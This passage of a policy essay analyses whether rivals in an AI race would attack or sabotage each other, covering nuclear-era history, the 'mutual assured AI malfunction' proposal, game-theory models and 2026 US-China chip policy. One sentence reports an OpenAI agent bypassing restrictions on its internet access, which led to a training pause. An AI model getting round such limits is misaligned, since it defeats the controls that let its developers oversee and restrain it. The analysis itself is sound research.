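Whether a shift counts as gradual also depends on what the other side can see. Progress that looks steady to the engineers doing the work could look like one large jump to a foreign government that learns of a year's progress all at once. Secrecy may therefore make a lead harder to copy but also make it seem more threatening.

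### What states have done in such windows

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Its leaders knew that the monopoly would end and that the Soviet Union was hostile, and some people urged them to act, but they did not attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes, though he mostly spoke of threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy.

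The United States refrained from attacking the Soviet Union first largely because of the likely losses in a war. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

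American officials also misjudged how much time they had. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953. Officials did not expect to fall behind for good, since the United States could keep building more and better bombs. In 1955 it still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

Moral objections also mattered. NSC 68, written after the Soviet test, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The case therefore doesn't show which consideration was decisive. It suggests that a closing window of opportunity isn't enough to cause a war, but it is a poor test of what a state would do if it expected permanent inferiority. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 were closer to that situation, and both went to war.

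States have been more willing to attack much weaker rivals. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the targets could respond with nuclear weapons. But the United States held back after the Kennedy administration considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

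These attacks were also much smaller than wars of conquest. They may only have delayed the programs they targeted, and some historians think the 1981 strike led Iraq to put more effort into a secret weapons program. An attacker has to consider this risk, because a rival that rebuilds in secret may be harder to stop the second time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that fell far behind in AI would do something similar to its rival's data centers. They predict that great powers would sabotage a rival's project before it could develop superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Since every government can foresee this, none would gain by racing ahead. They call this situation **mutual assured AI malfunction** (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

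The attacks would get more severe in steps:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those buildings.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI.

The proposal relies on sabotage being much cheaper than war, as a limited strike was in the earlier example. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defending a giant data center by burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders could still sabotage it, and an enemy could attack before it was finished.

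*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, is already the default, but that governments would have to maintain it. It recommends that rivals agree on which acts belong on each step of escalation, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a larger war. It also recommends that they build data centers far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

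Soon afterward, three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which examines the analogy with nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by a RAND author, lists several objections to MAIM. The threat isn't believable because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack.

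The last objection is right that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, requires a state to act before it is harmed, on a guess about what a training run might produce. In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate only after a weapon has exploded on its territory, and it knows when that has happened. Under MAIM, the leading state can exploit the uncertainty by adding compute in the small slices Fearon describes, so that no single addition seems worth attacking. This would make the threat of sabotage less effective, but it would also give the weaker state less reason to carry it out.

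But some attacks would not require hundreds of missiles. Hackers might spoil one crucial training run without anyone noticing for months. The RAND objection about targets is strong against bombing but much weaker against the first two steps on the list, though those steps may slow a project down without stopping it.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. It takes the United States as the leader and China as the attacker.

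| Claim | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow rapidly once AI does AI research | China could probably keep its nuclear deterrent |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust a dominant United States to leave it alone | China would fear escalation and might expect to catch up |
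| The United States backs down | 60% | Its public would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world | It might think China was bluffing |

Together these probabilities give about a 25 percent chance that the United States holds back because of sabotage or the threat of it. Lowering each probability by ten points would reduce the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39 percent. The probabilities are one person's judgment about events without a close precedent.

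Even a six-month delay could erase most of the American lead over China. Sabotage on that scale could also provoke the United States into sabotaging Chinese AI in return. Delaney thinks the United States would be more likely to back down if China agreed to limit its own development.

The nuclear analogy has another problem. Cold War deterrence worked best when each side's cities were exposed but its weapons were safe. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay exposed, as cities were. But if advanced AI helps run a country's defenses, its data centers may be more like missile silos, and an enemy is more tempted to strike first in a crisis when silos are exposed.

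### How likely is an attack?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make racing to superintelligence seem necessary also give rivals a reason to attack. A common argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, they argue, the other governments also know that they have to stop the leader before it finishes.

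A leader could escape this danger only if its rivals did not understand what it was building, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win the race. The first condition would contradict the argument for racing, and a project that huge is unlikely to stay secret. The third condition fits the present fairly well, since the leading countries are months apart, but no one has a secure lead in a race that close.

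Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other did too. Suppose, for illustration, that a state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. It should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, it should race whatever it expected the rival to do. Inspections could prevent a race in the first case, but the second would also require penalties for cheating.

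They think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. If the same data center can both serve customers and train a dangerous model, even a trustworthy government will struggle to prove that it isn't training one.

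The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who expect one country to gain total dominance suddenly. It does not show that an attack is likely, since governments may not share that expectation. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios for how AGI could lead to preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

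The second finding may seem surprising, because a state with a monopoly is not yet behind anyone. One possible reason is that, in the simple model, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning needed a much smaller decline to make it attack than a state with a 60 percent chance. A state with a monopoly might also expect the monopoly to limit the damage its rival could do in return.

Leaders' beliefs about AI could change these odds. Asked whether the race makes war more likely, Jack Clark of Anthropic answers in his newsletter, Import AI, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He describes an awkward choice for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI may become could help officials prepare but could also persuade them that they have to attack. Still, he notes that most people would think it crazy not to tell officials.

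China may not want to attack even if it expects to lose the race to develop AGI. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, suggests that it might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies take the risks of development, steal or copy the results, and try to apply them better. An attack would interrupt the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

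Some Americans have considered the reverse, a US attack on China. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, urges the United States to prepare for a surprise Chinese breakthrough. He wants officials to study diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centers as ways to prevent China from reaching AGI first. He does not recommend striking now, and he says planners must consider the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to bomb data centers for what they might do in the future.

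In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The strikes show that data centers are vulnerable, but they were not a preventive attack on an AI lead. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to weigh the consequences of starting one, and destroying cloud-computing sites in the Gulf could not have stopped American companies from developing AI at home. We can therefore infer little from the strikes about whether a country at peace would attack data centers.

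### Can the leader make an attack less attractive?

The leader could try to convince its rivals that they would survive its success. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States might credibly promise not to threaten other countries' existence, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They admit this would be very hard if everyone were certain the United States was about to gain such power.

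Penalties for breaking promises hurt a state less as it grows more powerful. Suppose a country that breaks a promise loses 1 unit of wealth through reduced trade and a damaged reputation. That is a tenth of its wealth if it has 10 units, but a hundredth if AI has raised its wealth to 100. Other countries may also have no way to punish a state that dominates them. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it was strong enough to ignore the penalties.

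Another difficulty is that, as Jervis noted, no government can bind its successors, and having great power could change the intentions of any of them. Patell and Guest separate this from the first difficulty because a larger penalty does not help much if nobody knows who will decide whether to incur it.

They therefore also look for **foreclosure guarantees**, steps after which the United States could no longer easily overpower its rivals. For example, the United States might build AI models that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or use hardware that prevents its AI from developing certain abilities. Delaney mentions a similar idea, in which the AI would also block attempts to create a successor without the safeguard, but he doubts that the United States would restrict itself so tightly. Rivals would also need some way to check that the United States had not kept an unrestricted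 copy.

Reassurance does not have to be perfect, however. A rival would have to believe that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. It would then put the chance of destruction at about 73 percent, below the 83 percent at which full-scale war became worthwhile in the example. Getting below the 28 percent threshold for a limited strike would be much harder, since each probability would have to fall to about 65 percent. Promises of restraint may therefore do more to prevent a war than to prevent sabotage.

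The leader could also slow its rise. In the model, the rising state avoids war if it spreads the same shift in power over enough periods, and it still ends up ahead. But it has to know roughly how large a shift per period would provoke its rival to attack, and be confident that a third country won't overtake it while it waits.

If promises fail, the leader can make attacks less likely to succeed or threaten to retaliate. Mueller discusses both in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Guards, decoys and spare data centers could reduce an attack's chance of success, but the leader has to pay for them in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever is still unprotected. Threats of retaliation cost less until the leader has to carry them out, but they work poorly against sabotage if nobody can prove who did it. Low-risk attacks are particularly hard to deter, because a hacker who risks almost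 nothing may try even when the odds are bad.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States focus on withstanding attacks and surprises instead of trying to win or slow the AI race. They want AI companies and their suppliers to be able to keep working through an attack, and the armed forces to be ready for sudden advances in a rival's AI. This is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, since data centers that can survive sabotage would undermine MAIM. The strategy might also lead China to attack before the United States finished making its data centers much harder to disable.

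## Are governments racing because they believe AI gains compound?

Any government that thought AI important would spend heavily on it. One that also believed AI gains compound would keep chips from its rivals even at a large cost to its own companies, guard its best models closely, and refuse to slow down without proof that its rivals were slowing down too. A government that didn't believe this could sell a rival last year's technology at a profit, because it wouldn't expect a slightly smaller lead today to mean a much smaller one later.

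### What Americans have said

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in American policy on technologies such as advanced chips. The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He called these technologies foundational and described computing as a force multiplier for technology in general. That makes chips cumulative in Van Evera's sense, but Sullivan did not claim that a lead in them grows by itself.

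Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came much closer to that claim in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies might have the most powerful models for a while. Because AI can help make better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the export controls hold back.

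Most other prominent statements claim only that AI matters enormously. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to the Epoch Times (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), he told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's name for AI in general, "super intelligence." These statements suggest a race with a finish line, but they don't explain why the winner's advantage would last. The winner might set the world's technical standards, gain a decisive weapon, or keep improving faster than everyone else.

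Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific reason that month for staying ahead. He said Chinese models were being used in attacks and that American labs at the frontier were the best defense. That argument would hold even if a lead in AI never grew.

### What China has said and done

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that AI had a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along. Under the government's AI Plus plan of August 2025, AI agents and smart devices are supposed to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. This focus on adoption is close to Ding's view that countries gain most by spreading a technology through their economies, which doesn't depend on a lead that compounds.

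Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely believed.

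There is some evidence against them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that opponents of a moratorium point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. However, this was a company's plan, and the four American giants intended to spend almost 14 times as much in 2026 alone. The Politburo also called for attention to "general AI" in April 2023, although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. A government with a secret program would not talk about it in public.

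China's treatment of models and chips may be better evidence of its beliefs than its speeches. Its government lets leading developers release their best models as open weights, which would be a poor way to protect a compounding lead. But a country that is behind has less to protect, and free models may take customers from American companies.

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under an American license. Yet according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent says they have ordered few while China tries to build its own. If Beijing thought a few months of extra compute could decide the race, it should want every H200 it could get. It seems to care more about not depending on a supplier that could cut it off. Chipmaking skill may also compound, though it would do so over decades.

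Chinese companies may be less patient than their government. Based on his own research, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Singh reports the claim in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

### Selling chips and restricting them

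Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. We would expect this from a government worried about compounding, regardless of how the controls have since affected the gap between the two countries.

Later policy fits the theory less well. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 he suggested that Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This is nearly the policy Sullivan had abandoned, under which the United States stayed a generation or two ahead and sold China older chips. That policy makes sense if staying a generation or two ahead is enough, but much less if every chip sold helps China catch up faster.

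That same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule against a large loophole that let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centers. Citing the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Singh says these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if a data center will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to customers.

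The two policies may reflect different officials' beliefs. According to the export bureau, Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing, and Bessent had complained about Commerce's delays. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits before meeting Xi. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters.

### Who is paying?

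Private companies do most of the American spending on AI. The government ran the Manhattan Project, but it has left companies to build frontier models. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The total, at most $800 million, is about a thousandth of what the four giants planned to invest in 2026. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing it to the Manhattan Project. It uses AI and government supercomputers to speed up science.

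A government that believed AI gains compound might still spend little if companies were already spending more than it could. But it would probably want more control over what they built and whom they sold it to. China's government has put more of its own money into chips. In 2024 it set up a semiconductor fund of about $47.5 billion, which again suggests it is seeking self-sufficiency.

### Would anyone slow down?

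American developers paused some of their work in 2026, mostly after accidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week halt to some training that summer and a longer delay to the company's largest planned run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI said in September it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with tools, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

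These pauses show that developers will give up some time when their own systems alarm them. How much ground they lose by pausing depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working gains about 8 percent on a developer that stops completely for two weeks. If it doubled every month, the rival would gain about 38 percent. A developer that accepts short pauses now could therefore refuse them later if AI progress speeds up.

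Anthropic has explicitly tied pausing to its lead over competitors. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators. A company that feared losing a compounding lead would make the same choice, because the other two steps need its competitors to act too.

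Governments have been less willing to slow down. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The talks were part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later in September they agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent said in November that he also expected them to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

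Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. In China's account, Xi called for cooperation to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

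Nothing announced so far requires either country to develop AI more slowly. A government gives up almost no relative power by warning a rival about an accident, so even governments that believed strongly that AI gains compound could agree to do it. Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." His objection was commercial, and he did not ask for proof that China would slow down too.

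### How the size of the prize changes the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows why beliefs about the prize matter so much. It models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by putting less effort into safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, less than half, of finishing first.

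Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

This is a prisoner's dilemma. When both accelerate, each still has an even chance of winning, so they accept the danger and gain nothing. If the left side is smaller than *c*, they face Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma instead, and each should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

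The stake multiplier can be used to calculate the size of the prize. Suppose being first brings 10 units immediately and 10/(1 − *k*) in total, on top of a *B* of 20. Let *x* be 0.3 and *c* be 10.

| Belief about compounding | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Hold back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| *k* = 0.9 | 70 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Two countries that trust each other can both hold back at *k* = 0.5, but at *k* = 0.9 each is tempted to accelerate even if it is certain the other won't. The threshold is *k* = 0.8, so officials who agree about the danger could disagree about whether to race solely because they disagree about how much AI gains compound.

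But governments could race without believing that AI gains compound. Even at a compounding level of *k* = 0.5, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to. At that level, it should also accelerate if it thinks the danger is small, since any *c* below 4 creates a prisoner's dilemma. VOA quotes Trump calling the technology "almost completely good," a view that could explain his reluctance to slow down just as well as a belief in compounding could.

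The expected date of AGI also affects whether countries race. In a version of the RAND model, the countries commit to a pace and receive a payoff each round until AGI arrives. With the *k* = 0.9 figures and a 50 percent chance of AGI each round, they can both hold back only if this gives each at least 10 units more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10 percent, about 1 unit is enough.

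Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries value the prize equally and see the same risks. They acknowledge that the second country might do better by learning from the first, in which case *A* could be smaller than *B* and the dilemma would disappear. China may place less value on finishing first if it mainly wants to spread AI through its economy.

Roussel and colleagues model a race between two countries in which one can start ahead. They find that the temptation to race is strongest when the countries are nearly level, and that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which many officials would dispute. Some of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

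### Profit, lobbying and prestige

Commercial interests explain some American decisions better than a belief in compounding does. The government takes a share of the revenue from H200 sales, and Trump objects to regulation because it might destroy wealth. But profit does not explain the export controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after Washington blocked exports of its H20 chip.

Rendall and colleagues put more weight on lobbying. They note that much of the talk about a race with China comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and benefit from favorable policies. They compare this to earlier cases in which interest groups exaggerated foreign threats, much as Snyder described in Japan. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

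But the companies do not all want the same policy. Amodei cites competition with China as a reason to sell it fewer chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that selling China more would benefit the United States. Lobbying can explain why talk of a race is so common, but officials still have to choose between opposing recommendations from companies that all claim to serve the national interest.

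Prestige probably matters to Trump, who told the Shenzhen summit that he was proud of America's place as "the world leader in superintelligence." It could explain why he keeps saying that the United States is far ahead, but not why his officials would restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, since few voters will hear about such a restriction.

Those officials evidently think that China's access to compute matters for American security. There is much less evidence that they expect a lead to grow by itself. AI developers have stated that belief most clearly. They have a commercial interest in persuading governments of it, but they also see more of their own research than anyone else does.
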